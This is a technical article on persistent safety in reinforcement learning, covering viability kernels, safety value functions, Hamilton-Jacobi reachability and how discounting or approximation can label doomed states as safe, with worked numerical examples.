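# Persistent safety in reinforcement learning: avoiding failure at all future times, and why approximation can break the guarantee

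## What it means to avoid failure at every future time

A controlled system is persistently safe if its actions can be chosen so that it avoids failure at every future time. Control theorists have long studied whether a vehicle or a power plant can stay within its limits indefinitely. The same question now arises in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act by trial and error. Standard training methods optimise averages and give the distant future little weight, so a controller can score well, run for a thousand steps without an incident, and still be on course to fail.

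### States, actions and failure

Reinforcement learning usually models its task as a Markov decision process. Each state of the process includes everything about the present that affects what happens next. For a car on a straight road, the state includes both position and speed. At each time step the controller picks an action, and the system moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A reward function scores each step. A policy is a rule that picks the action from the state, possibly with some randomness. The usual aim is to find a policy that maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

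Safety is defined by a failure set, the states that the system must never enter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes this set with a safety margin, a number for each state that is negative exactly when the state is a failure. A typical choice is the distance to the nearest obstacle.

The margin describes only the present moment. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car one metre from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which will hit the wall whatever the driver does. The danger is harder to detect in less extreme cases. Suppose the brakes can slow the car by 8 metres per second every second. From 100 miles per hour, about 45 metres per second, the car then needs 125 metres to stop. If it starts braking 100 metres from the wall,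 it has a large margin but will still hit the wall more than three seconds later, at 20 metres per second. A check covering only the next three seconds would miss the collision.

A state is doomed if it is not yet a failure but failure is unavoidable whatever the controller does. The states that are neither failures nor doomed make up the viability kernel, the largest set of states from which the system can avoid failure forever. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) points out that a controller that only avoids failure one step at a time may eventually reach a state where every action leads to failure. A trajectory can stay in the kernel indefinitely, but once it leaves, it fails within finite time.

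*A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) gives a five-state example in which a spaceship hovers under gravity that grows stronger near the ground. States 1, 2 and 3 form the kernel, the states from which the ship can avoid crashing forever. State 5 is the crash, and the ship cannot avoid it from state 4. State 3 is safe in this sense even though the ship can never climb back to state 1 or 2, because it can stay in state 3 forever by repeating the only action that keeps it there.

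Proving that a state is safe rarely requires the whole viability kernel. In a control invariant set, every state has some action that keeps the system inside the set. If the set also excludes failure states, a controller that starts there can stay safe forever by always choosing such an action. The union of two such sets is another, so there is a largest one, which is the viability kernel. When transitions are random, Oh and colleagues require every possible next state to lie inside the set. *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (Liu, Yang and Ozay, 2020) similarly requires the chosen action to work against every disturbance in an allowed range. A set that the system never leaves under any disturbance in such a range is called a robust invariant set.

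In *Infinite Time Reachability*, Bertsekas (1972) proved that if some policy, even one that changes over time, can keep a system in a safe region forever, then a policy that depends only on the current state can too.

The safety value of a state is the lowest safety margin the system will reach from that state onward if it takes the best available actions. The car at 100 metres has a positive margin but a negative safety value. A safety critic is a learned function that estimates whether, or by how much, the system can stay safe after taking a given action in a given state.

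### A worked example

Let the state be a single number x. At each step it doubles, and the controller adds a correction u between −1 and 1, so the next state is x' = 2x + u. The system fails when |x| exceeds 10, and the safety margin is 10 − |x|. The system is a little like a stick balanced on a hand, in that any deviation grows by itself and the controller has limited strength to oppose it.

The best action is the one that brings the next state as close to zero as possible. If |x| is at most 1/2, the controller can cancel the deviation completely with u = −2x. For larger positive x it must push back at full strength, u = −1, and the case of negative x is the mirror image. Subtracting 1 from both sides of x' = 2x − 1 gives

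x' − 1 = 2(x − 1).

Under full correction, then, the distance from 1 doubles at every step. A state that starts exactly at 1 stays there, one that starts below 1 falls back towards zero, and one that starts even slightly above 1 grows without limit. The viability kernel is therefore |x| ≤ 1. The states that have not yet failed lie between −10 and 10, and nine tenths of them will eventually fail whatever control is applied.

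By the same equation, a start x₀ above 1 reaches 1 + 2^N(x₀ − 1) after N steps of full correction. It survives those N steps exactly when this value is at most 10, which means x₀ ≤ 1 + 9/2^N.

| Steps to survive, N | Largest \|x\| that can do it | Share of these states that are doomed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90% |
| 1 | 5.5 | 82% |
| 3 | 2.125 | 53% |
| 5 | 1.281 | 22% |
| 10 | 1.0088 | 0.9% |
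| 20 | 1.0000086 | 0.0009% |

The share never reaches zero. A system that starts at 1.001, one of the remaining doomed states, looks well behaved for the first ten steps. Under perfect control, it reaches 1.032 after five steps and 2.024 after ten, still almost 8 short of failure. It then reaches 5.096 at step 12 and 9.192 at step 13, and fails at step 14, at 17.384.

As N grows, the set of states that can survive N steps shrinks toward the kernel, the set of states that can survive forever. Each set contains the next, because a state that can survive N + 1 steps can also survive N, and every set contains the kernel, because a state that can survive forever can survive any number of steps. Liu and colleagues compute these sets by starting with all states that have not failed and repeatedly keeping only those from which some action leads back into the previous set. In the example, each repetition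 replaces a bound b by (b + 1)/2, which gives 10, 5.5, 3.25, 2.125 and so on. The only error that stopping early introduces is to mark doomed states as safe, so the resulting set cannot guarantee safety.

One can also work outward from a known control invariant set, repeatedly adding the states that can reach it. *On the Convergence of the Backward Reachable Sets* (2022) studies this procedure for linear systems under disturbances. In the example, starting from x = 0, where u = 0 keeps the system at rest, gives |x| ≤ 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. Each of these sets is itself control invariant, so stopping early leaves out some safe states but includes no doomed ones.

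Bertsekas showed that the outside sequence need not converge to the kernel, and gave a scalar system in which some states can survive any finite number of steps but not forever. A simpler construction has the same defect. In one state, the controller names a whole number n, and the system runs for n steps and then fails. The controller can survive any given horizon by naming a large enough number, but no choice lets it survive forever. Bertsekas ruled out such cases with a compactness condition, which holds, for instance, when the dynamics are continuous and the allowed states, actions and disturbances form closed and bounded sets. The example meets this condition, but its sequence converges to the kernel without reaching it in any finite number of steps. With finitely many states and actions, the sequence does reach the kernel, because each step either removes at least one state or changes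 nothing from then on. The spaceship needs only one step, because every action in state 4 leads to the crash.

### Four requirements and what they permit

A designer can define a safe policy in several ways, which differ in the behavior they allow. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) identifies seven common formulations. Four requirements matter most for persistent safety.

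The simplest is a fixed horizon: no failure for N steps. It places no condition at all on step N + 1.

The most common formulation is a budget on expected cost. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function and a budget d to the ordinary process. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted reward among those whose expected discounted cost, the expected value of c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …, is at most d. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) uses this standard form. Wachi and colleagues explain that the formulation is popular because the cost has the same mathematical structure as the reward, so an algorithm can combine the two into one weighted sum and reuse existing methods. In their survey, most of the algorithms in the well-known open-source libraries use either this formulation or a variant that requires the budget to hold with probability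 one. A claim of "safe reinforcement learning" without further detail therefore quite likely refers to a cost budget.

A third possibility is to cap the probability of ever failing, for example at 5%. Finally, the designer can require that, with probability one, failure never occurs. Oh and colleagues call a process with this last requirement safety-critical. They object to budgets because budgets still allow rare catastrophic failures on individual trajectories.

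The example system shows how four requirements differ: a horizon of 20 steps, a discounted cost budget of 0.02 with γ = 0.9, a 5% cap on the probability of failure, and never failing. An episode ends at its first failure, which has a cost of 1, so a failure at step t has a discounted cost of 0.9^t. The controller always acts as well as possible, and only the starting states vary.

| Where episodes start | What happens | No failure for 20 steps | Expected cost ≤ 0.02 | Failure probability ≤ 5% | Never fails |
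|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always at 1.000005 | Certain failure at step 21 | Yes | No (0.109) | No | No |
| 10% at 1.0002, the rest at 0 | One episode in ten fails at step 16 | No | Yes (0.019) | No | No |
| 5% at 5, the rest at 0 | One episode in twenty fails at step 2 | No | No (0.041) | Yes | No |
| Anywhere in \|x\| ≤ 1 | No failure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A policy can meet any one of the three weaker requirements while violating all the others. The fixed horizon allows a policy that is certain to fail just after the horizon ends. The budget allows frequent failure if it comes late, and the probability cap allows rare failure at any time, even early on. A policy that never fails meets all three weaker requirements.

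*Safe Score Matching* (2026) points out that even an optimal policy can meet a budget while individual trajectories violate safety, because the budget averages over starting states and trajectories. The second row also illustrates this, since nine safe starts offset one doomed start in the average.

Discounting also loosens the budget over time. Brahmanage and Kumar track the remaining budget along a trajectory by subtracting each cost and dividing by γ, so an unspent budget grows. With γ = 0.9, a budget of 0.02 left unspent for 38 steps grows to 0.02/0.9^38, or about 1.1, which is more than the cost of one failure. A policy that is certain to fail at step 38 therefore meets the budget even without averaging. Brahmanage and Kumar use "persistent safety set" for the states from which the expected discounted future cost can stay within the remaining budget. With a positive budget, this property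 is weaker than avoiding failure forever, though both are called persistent safety.

For a finite episode, a designer can choose a budget that caps the probability of failure. The chance of at least one failure is never larger than the expected number of time steps spent in failure, so an undiscounted budget of 0.05 on that number guarantees a failure probability of at most 5%. Wachi and colleagues class this as a conservative approximation, because the budget also rejects some policies that respect the cap. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) shows how discounting weakens the guarantee. If δ is the intended cap and the episode has time steps 0 to T, their constraint allows an average cost of δ/(T + 1) per step, weighted by the discount. The failure probability is then at most δκ, where κ is the average of 1/γ^t over the episode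 and γ is the discount factor. For δ = 1% and γ = 0.99, this bound is 1.7% at T = 100 and 30% at T = 500. At T = 1,000 it exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

Dividing the allowance by κ restores the intended cap but makes the constraint stricter. At T = 1,000, the divisor is about 2,300. Mestres and colleagues nevertheless trained with γ below 1 because it worked better in practice. That seems defensible for a robot task with short episodes, but it doesn't help someone who needs safety indefinitely.

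Several recent formulations try to close the gap between a budget and a strict requirement. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) limits the expected onward cost from every point the process can reach, whereas an ordinary constrained process limits only the expected cost from the start. If failure is certain at step 38, this kind of limit, set at 0.02 on discounted cost, would be broken after one step, when the onward cost rises to 0.9^37, just above 0.02. The limit still allows small repeated risks. A one in five hundred chance of failure at every step keeps the onward cost below 0.02, yet failure eventually occurs with probability one. The paper contrasts its approach with anytime constraints, which cap the accumulated cost at every moment of a trajectory and lead to policies that track a running total.

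Another proposal constrains the worst moment instead of the sum. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines persistent safety as keeping the maximum violation along a trajectory within the limit with probability one. In terms of margins, the smallest margin over all time must not be negative. For computation, however, it uses an expected peak cost with a discounted recursion, which reintroduces both the average and the discount factor.

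Removing the discount is more promising when the aim is to cap the probability of ever failing. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) takes systems that must, with a required probability, reach a goal while avoiding obstacles, and recasts the task as a constrained process with long-run average rewards. In a simple case where failure is permanent and each step spent in it has a cost of 1, the expected long-run average cost equals the probability of ever failing, because a trajectory's average cost is 1 if it ever fails, however late, and 0 if it does not.

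A budget of zero also works under any discount factor. Massiani and colleagues prove that a controller's discounted risk, which in discrete time is γ^t for a failure at step t, is zero if and only if the controller never fails. This holds because γ^t, however small, is positive for every finite t. Discounting therefore preserves the guarantee if the risk must be exactly zero, but the guarantee can fail if the budget is positive or if a numerical method cannot distinguish a tiny risk from zero. Castellano and colleagues make the corresponding point that a learned critic of finite accuracy does not preserve persistent safety, even with a cautious threshold.

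Wachi and colleagues note that the strict requirement usually lowers the achievable reward because it excludes more policies. Sometimes no policy can satisfy it.

### When a finite horizon is reasonable

A controller that checks safety over only a finite horizon can move the system from a safe state to a doomed one, as well as overlook states that were already doomed. Suppose the example system is at 0.9, well inside the kernel, and the controller accepts any action whose result can survive 13 further steps. The action u = −0.799 leads to 1.001, which can survive 13 steps, so the check passes. But staying in the kernel required u to be −0.8 or lower, so failure is now unavoidable. At the next step the best reachable state is 1.002, and no action passes the 13-step check, but it is too late to recover. A policy that gains reward near the boundary of the kernel will learn to take such actions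 if training allows them.

A common fix is to keep the finite horizon and constrain where the plan ends. Model predictive control plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. It often includes such a terminal constraint, and Massiani and colleagues stress how much the safety guarantee depends on it. If the plan must end inside a known control invariant set, the system can stay in that set afterwards, so a finite calculation can guarantee safety at every future time. The set need not be large. In the example, a five-step plan that must end within |x| ≤ 0.5 is available from every start with |x| ≤ 0.984, which is nearly the whole kernel.

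Without a terminal condition, a finite horizon is still reasonable if the task really ends and nothing can go wrong afterwards. Mestres and colleagues use finite episodes to train a humanoid robot and a small drone that flies between waypoints. A drone that lands and switches off its motors only needs to be safe until then. If the episode instead stops in mid-air, safety until the end is not enough, because the drone could be heading for a wall at full speed.

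In a system with finitely many states, a horizon at least as long as the number of states that have not failed is exact for worst-case avoidance, because the shrinking sequence of survivor sets must have stopped changing by then. In continuous systems, some states can avoid failure for N steps but not forever, and the thickness of this layer depends on how fast errors grow. If the state in the example grew by a factor of 1.2 per step instead of 2, the kernel would be |x| ≤ 5 and the N-step survivors would reach out to 5 + 5/1.2^N. Ten steps would then leave a layer 0.81 thick on each side, compared with 0.009 in the original system. A horizon tuned on a system where errors grow quickly may therefore be far too short for one where they grow slowly.

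Unbounded random disturbances leave the designer less choice. If normally distributed noise is added to the example, then at every step, whatever the controller does, the probability that the state leaves the allowed range is at least the probability of a single shock larger than 10 in size. Over an infinite time failure becomes certain, so the kernel for failure-free operation is empty and no cap on the failure probability below 100% can hold for all time. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) cites unbounded noise as the reason for defining viability over a finite horizon T. Under this definition, a state is viable if some policy avoids failure for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. A safety claim based on this definition is accurate as long as it states T and δ and is not taken to cover step T + 1.

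## Computing exactly which states can stay safe

In a fully known system, one equation ties the safety value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it. Let l(x) be the safety margin of state x, and let f(x, u) be the next state after action u. The lowest margin from now on is either the present margin or the lowest one still to come, whichever is smaller, and the controller can influence only what is still to come. The safety value V therefore satisfies

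V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }.

Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, call this the safety Bellman equation. They also give a version for state-action pairs, Q(x, u) = min{ l(x), max over u' of Q(f(x, u), u') }, which a perfect safety critic would compute. The safety Bellman equation has no discount factor and no sum, so a failure a thousand steps away lowers V as much as the same failure one step away.

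Often we only need to know whether a state can stay safe, not by how much. The equation covers this case if the margin is +1 outside the failure set and −1 inside it. V then also takes only these two values, and the equation reduces to the rule that a state is safe if it is not a failure and some action leads to a safe state. Castellano and colleagues use the same rule but write 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe.

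If an action can have several outcomes, V(f(x, u)) is replaced by the lowest value of V among them. The calculation then depends on which transitions are possible, but not on how likely they are.

### Marking the unsafe states

With finitely many states and known, deterministic transitions, a simple procedure finds the viability kernel. It starts by labeling the failure states unsafe and all other states safe. In each round, it relabels as unsafe any safe state whose actions all lead to unsafe states. It stops when a round changes nothing.

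The procedure must end because every round except the last marks at least one new state. *Adapting Behaviors via Reactive Synthesis* (2021) uses the same argument to bound the running time of a similar iteration. If the system has n states and at least one is a failure, at most n − 1 rounds can change a label, and one more round confirms that nothing is left to change. A corridor in which each state leads only to the next, with failure at the end, comes close to this limit because each round marks only one new state.

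The result is exact because the procedure never marks a state that could stay safe and never leaves a doomed state labelled safe. A state marked in round k fails within k steps whatever the controller does, because in round 1 all its actions lead to failure, in round 2 they all lead to failure or to states marked in round 1, and so on. When the procedure stops, every state still labelled safe has an action leading to another such state, so these states form a control invariant set and none of them is doomed. The designer can use these actions directly as a safe policy.

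Computer scientists use the same procedure to solve games on graphs in which an opponent tries to force a failure. *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) computes, for increasing i, the set of states from which the opponent can force failure within i moves, and takes the remaining states as the safe set. A robust controller faces the same problem, with the disturbance as its opponent.

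Instead of checking every transition in every round, a faster method gives each state a counter of the actions that still lead to a safe state. Whenever a state becomes unsafe, the program lowers the counters of the states that lead to it and marks any state whose counter reaches zero as unsafe. This way, it processes each transition only once, in line with the bound in *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022), where running time is proportional to the number of transitions. For a million states with ten actions each, this takes about ten million operations, whereas the round-by-round method could take up to ten trillion.

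With infinitely many states, the procedure may never stop. *GenSys* (2021) runs it on logical formulas, each of which can describe infinitely many states, and proves that if the procedure stops, the answer is correct and as large as possible. *Localized Attractor Computations for Infinite-State Games (Full Version)* (2024) gives an example where it never stops. It also never stops on the doubling system x' = 2x + u.

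### Four states with four solutions

The marking procedure starts with a set of states marked "safe" and only removes states from it. A small example shows why the starting point matters. A system in state A or state B can only stay where it is, while state D leads to G, the failure state. The correct labels are safe for A and B, doomed for D and failed for G.

The equation settles G, which is a failure, and D, whose only action leads to G. For A it says only that A is safe if A is safe, and the same goes for B. Four labellings therefore satisfy it:

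| Labelling | A | B | D | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | safe | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
| Misses B | safe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| Misses A | unsafe | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
| Everything is unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |

Repeated updating never changes the labels of A and B. If every state starts labeled safe, the iteration corrects G, then D, and stops at the right answer, but if every state starts labeled unsafe, it stops immediately at the wrong one. With numerical margins, the equation has infinitely many solutions. For example, if A has margin 3, the equation for A is V(A) = min{3, V(A)}, which any number up to 3 satisfies.

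Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations*, worked out in continuous time which starting functions are good enough for the iteration to converge to the true V. The update preserves order, meaning that raising a candidate function somewhere never lowers the result anywhere. An iteration that starts at or above V therefore never falls below it. After one update it is also no higher than the margin l, so it then stays at or below the sequence that starts from l. Because that sequence descends to V, the iteration also converges to V. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* relies on the same monotonicity for its own update, which also need not be a contraction, and likewise starts from an upper bound.

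Starting below V can produce values that are too low but never too high, so the final answer is at worst over-cautious, by an amount that depends on the system. In tests by Herbert and colleagues on a simple model of position and speed, a start that wrongly marked randomly placed circles still converged to the exact answer. Starting from zero everywhere gave a slightly over-cautious result, and one extreme start got stuck with the whole state space marked unsafe. A state whose value is too low can recover if some action leads to a state with the correct value, but state A leads only to itself, so its value stays too low.

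They studied other starting points to speed up the computation. If a drone picks up a load, the safety values computed without the load may be a better first guess than the raw margin. Across their examples, which included a ten-dimensional quadcopter model, reusing old values was 1.6 times faster than starting afresh.

### Why the update is not a contraction

The distance between two candidate functions is their largest difference at any state. An update is a contraction if it multiplies this distance by at most some fixed factor below 1, the same for every pair of candidates. The safety update is not a contraction. The labelling "all safe" is +1 at every state and "all unsafe" is −1, so they start 2 apart. The first update changes G to −1 in the "all safe" labelling, and the second changes D to −1. The "all unsafe" labelling never changes. The two labellings still differ by 2 at A and B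 after any number of updates.

The same problem occurs in every system whose margins have a lower bound. If V equals a constant c everywhere, with c at or below that bound, the update returns min{l(x), c} = c, so V is a solution. There are infinitely many such constants and therefore infinitely many solutions, while a contraction can have only one.

Ordinary value learning relies on contraction. Its update has the form max over u of r + γV(next state), so if two candidate value functions differ by at most d, their updates differ by at most γd. With γ = 0.9, less than 1% of any initial disagreement remains after 50 updates. The starting point therefore doesn't matter, which helps when learning starts from a neural network with random weights. Temporal-difference methods, which nudge each estimate towards a target computed from the estimate at the next state, depend on the same property.

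Contraction also corrects errors made during training. Suppose the system stays in A and earns a reward of 0.3 per step. With γ = 0.9, the ordinary value of A is 3. If an error lowers the estimate to −0.5, the next exact update gives 0.3 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.15, and after 50 updates the estimate is within 0.02 of the true value. Now suppose instead that A has a safety margin of 3 and the same error lowers its safety value to −0.5. The safety update gives min{3, −0.5} = −0.5, and further updates will never raise it.

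Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Contract2Reach* that a contraction gives a neural network a single well-defined target to fit. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *λ-Reachability* that even the safety equation for one fixed policy, with no maximum over actions, is not a contraction. The four-state example is such a case, since none of its states offers a choice of action. The usual remedy is a discount factor, which Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues used in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* to obtain a unique solution, though of a modified problem.

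### Continuous states: Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

The states of a vehicle or a robot form a continuum, so a program cannot list them all. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the safety value as a function over this continuum. The value measures how close to failure the system must come, and its sign shows whether the system can avoid failure. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, trace the method to the theory of differential games.

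Let V(x, t) be the best achievable value of the lowest margin over the next t seconds, and let f(x, u) now stand for the rate at which the state changes. Over a short time Δt the state moves by f(x, u)Δt, which changes the value by about Δt times ∇V · f(x, u), where ∇V is the gradient of V. Applying the safety equation to this short step and letting Δt shrink to zero gives

min{ l(x) − V(x, t), max over u of ∇V · f(x, u) − ∂V/∂t } = 0, with V(x, 0) = l(x).

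At each state, one of the two terms is zero. Either the worst moment is now and V equals the present margin, or the worst moment lies ahead and V changes with the horizon at the rate the best control allows. The best control is the one that moves the state in the direction that increases V fastest. If there are disturbances, the calculation assumes the worst one at each moment. Without the comparison with l(x), the method would check only the state at the end of the period, so a car that drove through a wall and came out on the other side would count as safe.

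A computer solves the equation on a grid of states. It starts with V equal to the margin at every grid point, then gradually extends the horizon until the values converge. Wang and colleagues do this for a small car on a race track in a 6 by 4 metre area. The car's five state variables are its two position coordinates, heading, speed and turning rate. It must stay on the track and keep its speed between 0.1 and 1.5 metres per second, and it can speed up or slow down by at most 1 metre per second every second. The values converge at a horizon of 5 seconds. The safe region shrinks away from the edges of the track as speed rises, because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn.

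Their grid has 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17 points, about 159 million, which take up 1.3 gigabytes at 8 bytes each. Each additional state variable with 20 grid values multiplies the memory by 20, so a sixth variable would raise it to 25 gigabytes, a seventh to about 500 gigabytes, and an eighth to 10 terabytes. A finer grid also needs shorter time steps, so halving the spacing in all five dimensions multiplies the computation by 2⁵ × 2 = 64. Wang and colleagues put the practical limit at about six dimensions on standard hardware. Bansal and colleagues describe ways to exceed this limit for systems that split into smaller parts, including a ten-dimensional quadrotor model, but many systems do not split.

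Replacing the grid with a neural network also avoids the limit, but it again requires a contraction. Lee and colleagues obtain one without discounting. They divide a finite horizon into time slices and work backwards from the margin. The update for each slice averages a value from the neighbouring slice, which has already been computed, with a value from the slice being solved. Because the unknown function gets only part of the weight, each update shrinks the difference between any two estimates of it. They prove that the exact scheme converges to the undiscounted finite-horizon value as the time steps shrink, and they train networks for systems with up to 40 dimensions. The trained networks are still approximations, and even the exact answer covers only the chosen horizon.

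### Stopping early, and the limits of a grid

Extending the horizon never raises V(x, t), because the minimum then includes more moments. A computation that starts from the margin therefore approaches the true value from above. If it is stopped early, some doomed states still count as safe, as with the shrinking sets of the doubling system. *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2022) shows that an iteration starting inside the viability kernel stays inside it, as the growing sets did in that example.

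The computation can be far from finished even when the values change little between rounds. For example, suppose a cart rolls 1 millimetre closer to a cliff at every step, whatever the controller does, and its margin is its distance from the cliff in metres. Each round lowers the value by 0.001. A program that stops when no value changes by more than 0.01 will stop after the first round and declare almost every position safe, even though the cart eventually goes over the cliff from all of them. If the update were a contraction with factor γ and changed a candidate by at most ε, that candidate would be within ε/(1 − γ) of the solution. The undiscounted equation gives no such bound.

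Even a completed computation is only as accurate as its grid. Standard schemes converge to the true V(x, t) as the spacing shrinks, but a coarse grid can mark states as safe that will eventually fail. Suppose a program for the doubling system uses grid points 1.5 apart and rounds each next state to the nearest one. From 1.5, full correction leads to 2, which rounds back to 1.5. The program therefore marks 1.5 as safe, but the actual system goes through 2, 3, 5 and 9 and fails at 17. With spacing h, this rounding can wrongly accept states up to h/2 beyond the kernel.

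Wang and colleagues also point out that the infinite-horizon value need not be continuous. In the doubling system, V is 10 − |x| inside the kernel, where it never falls below 9. Just outside, the deviation grows without limit and V is minus infinity. The values inside the kernel don't indicate that this drop is near, and no grid or smooth function can reproduce it exactly.

### Every level set is control invariant

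The exact value offers more than a single boundary between safe and doomed. For any number α that is zero or more, take the set of states with V(x) ≥ α. By the safety equation, V(x) is no larger than the best value reachable in one step. So from any state in the set, some action leads to a state whose value is again at least α, and the system can stay in the set forever. The equation also says that V(x) is no larger than l(x), so the margin never drops below α along the way. (The argument assumes that a best action exists, which the compactness condition of Bertsekas ensures.)

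The proof assumes only that V satisfies the equation, so it holds for every solution, including the over-cautious ones. In the four-state example, the labelling that misses B still describes a control invariant set, which contains only A. The true safety value is therefore the largest solution. If another solution W equals α at a state, the controller can keep W at or above α from then on, so the margin never falls below α and the true value is at least α. A theorem by Castellano and colleagues describes all the solutions of the yes/no equation.

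*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) proves that level sets are invariant in continuous time with disturbances, and uses this result to handle cases where the range assumed for the disturbances may be wrong in some regions. If the range is right everywhere on the surface where V equals some α ≥ 0, the safe policy keeps the system inside that surface, even if the range is wrong elsewhere. So if the model may be unreliable near the edge of the kernel, a controller can keep the system in a smaller set and preserve the guarantee there.

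The raw margin lacks this property. In the doubling system, the states with a margin of at least 5 are those with |x| ≤ 5, but the best next state from 5 is 9. An unfinished computation fails in the same way. After three rounds the program accepts |x| ≤ 2.125, but the best next state from 2.125 is 3.25. In both cases, the function at some states exceeds the best value reachable in one step, which cannot happen when the exact equation holds. Discounting or any error in fitting V can produce the same excess, so the level sets of a discounted or learned value need not be invariant.

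## Discounting, and why it marks doomed states as safe

The undiscounted safety update can leave a wrongly low value in place forever, and it gives a neural network no single function to fit. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, removed both problems with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Their equation is

V(x) = (1 − γ) l(x) + γ min{ l(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }.

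The right-hand side is a weighted average of the present margin and the undiscounted update. When γ = 1, the equation reduces to the undiscounted one, and when γ = 0, the value equals the present margin.

The discounted update is a contraction. If two candidate functions differ by at most d at every state, their best next values also differ by at most d. Taking the minimum with l(x) cannot widen the gap, and multiplying by γ shrinks it to at most γd. The equation therefore has one solution, and repeated updates approach it from any starting function. In the four-state example, an error that lowers the value of state A now fades with further updates, as it would in an ordinary reward value.

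Existing reinforcement learning algorithms can learn safety values once the programmer changes the target. Fisac and colleagues checked the results of Q-learning, which keeps an estimate for each state and action, against analytic and numerical solutions. They then learned safe sets and controllers for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables, about three times as many as a grid can handle. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance (2026)* applies a discounted operator of this kind and notes that it matches the original equation only as γ approaches 1.

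### A random end to the episode

Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, interpret γ as the probability that the episode continues. If the episode ends now, which happens with probability 1 − γ, only the present margin counts; otherwise the future counts too. A failure far in the future therefore matters little, because the episode will probably end before the system reaches it.

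This reading is exact for a single step but not for a whole trajectory. Suppose the margins along a trajectory are 1, then 5, then −1 forever, with γ = 0.9. The lowest margin seen before a random end is 1 with probability 0.19 and −1 with probability 0.81, so its average is −0.62. The equation instead gives −0.26 for the first state, using its value of −0.4 for the second. The results differ because the equation takes the minimum of a margin and an average, which is never lower than the average of the minima. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning (2026)* criticises the approach for inserting the discount ad hoc, and this example gives some support to that criticism.

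In the example, both numbers are above the true safety value, −1. The discounted value is never below the true one. Applying the discounted update to the true value V gives (1 − γ) l(x) + γV(x), because the minimum in the update is then V(x) itself. This result is at least V(x) because the margin l(x) is at least V(x). Raising a candidate never lowers its update, so further updates never lower the result, and they converge to the discounted value. The same argument shows that lowering γ never lowers the discounted value.

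Even with exact values, discounting can therefore mark a doomed state as safe, but it can't mark a safe state as doomed. A negative value means the state is doomed or has failed, while a value of zero or more may belong to a doomed state or to one that can stay safe. A safety claim requires the opposite guarantee, that no doomed state is marked as safe.

### A chain of doomed states

A chain of states shows how large the error can be. State k leads only to state k − 1 and has margin k. State 0 is the failure state, with margin −1, and the system stays there. Every state in the chain is doomed, so every true safety value is −1.

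Because the next value is always lower than the present margin, the equation becomes V_k = (1 − γ)k + γV_{k−1}, with V_0 = −1. Its solution is

V_k = k − γ/(1 − γ) + (γ/(1 − γ) − 1)γ^k.

With γ = 0.9 this is k − 9 + 8 × 0.9^k. The values of states 1 to 4 are −0.80, −0.52, −0.17 and 0.25, so state 4 is the lowest-numbered doomed state that is marked as safe. A controller that waits for the value to turn negative doesn't react until state 3, when nothing can prevent the failure.

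A stricter threshold does not solve the problem. At γ = 0.9, state 10 scores 3.79, while a state that keeps a margin of 3 forever scores 3, so any threshold that rejects state 10 also rejects the permanently safe state. The ranking also affects control. If a system with margin 5 can move to either state, the action with the higher discounted value leads to failure.

| γ | First doomed state marked safe | First doomed state that outranks a permanent margin of 3 | Updates that guarantee halving an initial error |
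|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 14 | 29 | 69 |
| 0.9999 | 141 | 283 | 6,932 |

At γ = 0.99, the first false label in the chain appears 14 steps from failure, well short of the 100 steps given by 1/(1 − γ), which people often treat as the effective horizon of a discounted problem. For γ near 1, the first false label appears at about √(2/(1 − γ)) steps, so looking ten times as far ahead requires making 1 − γ a hundred times smaller. Catching every failure up to 1,000 steps away requires a γ of about 0.999998. At that value, the contraction guarantees only that an error halves in roughly 350,000 updates.

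The exact numbers depend on the margins, since a long stretch of large margins can outweigh a shallow failure at the end. Suppose no margin exceeds M, every failure has a margin of −d or lower, and every doomed state fails within t steps. The discounted value of a doomed state is at most M − (M + d)γ^t, so all labels are correct if γ^t is greater than M/(M + d). With M = 10, d = 1 and t = 100, a γ of 0.99905 or higher is enough.

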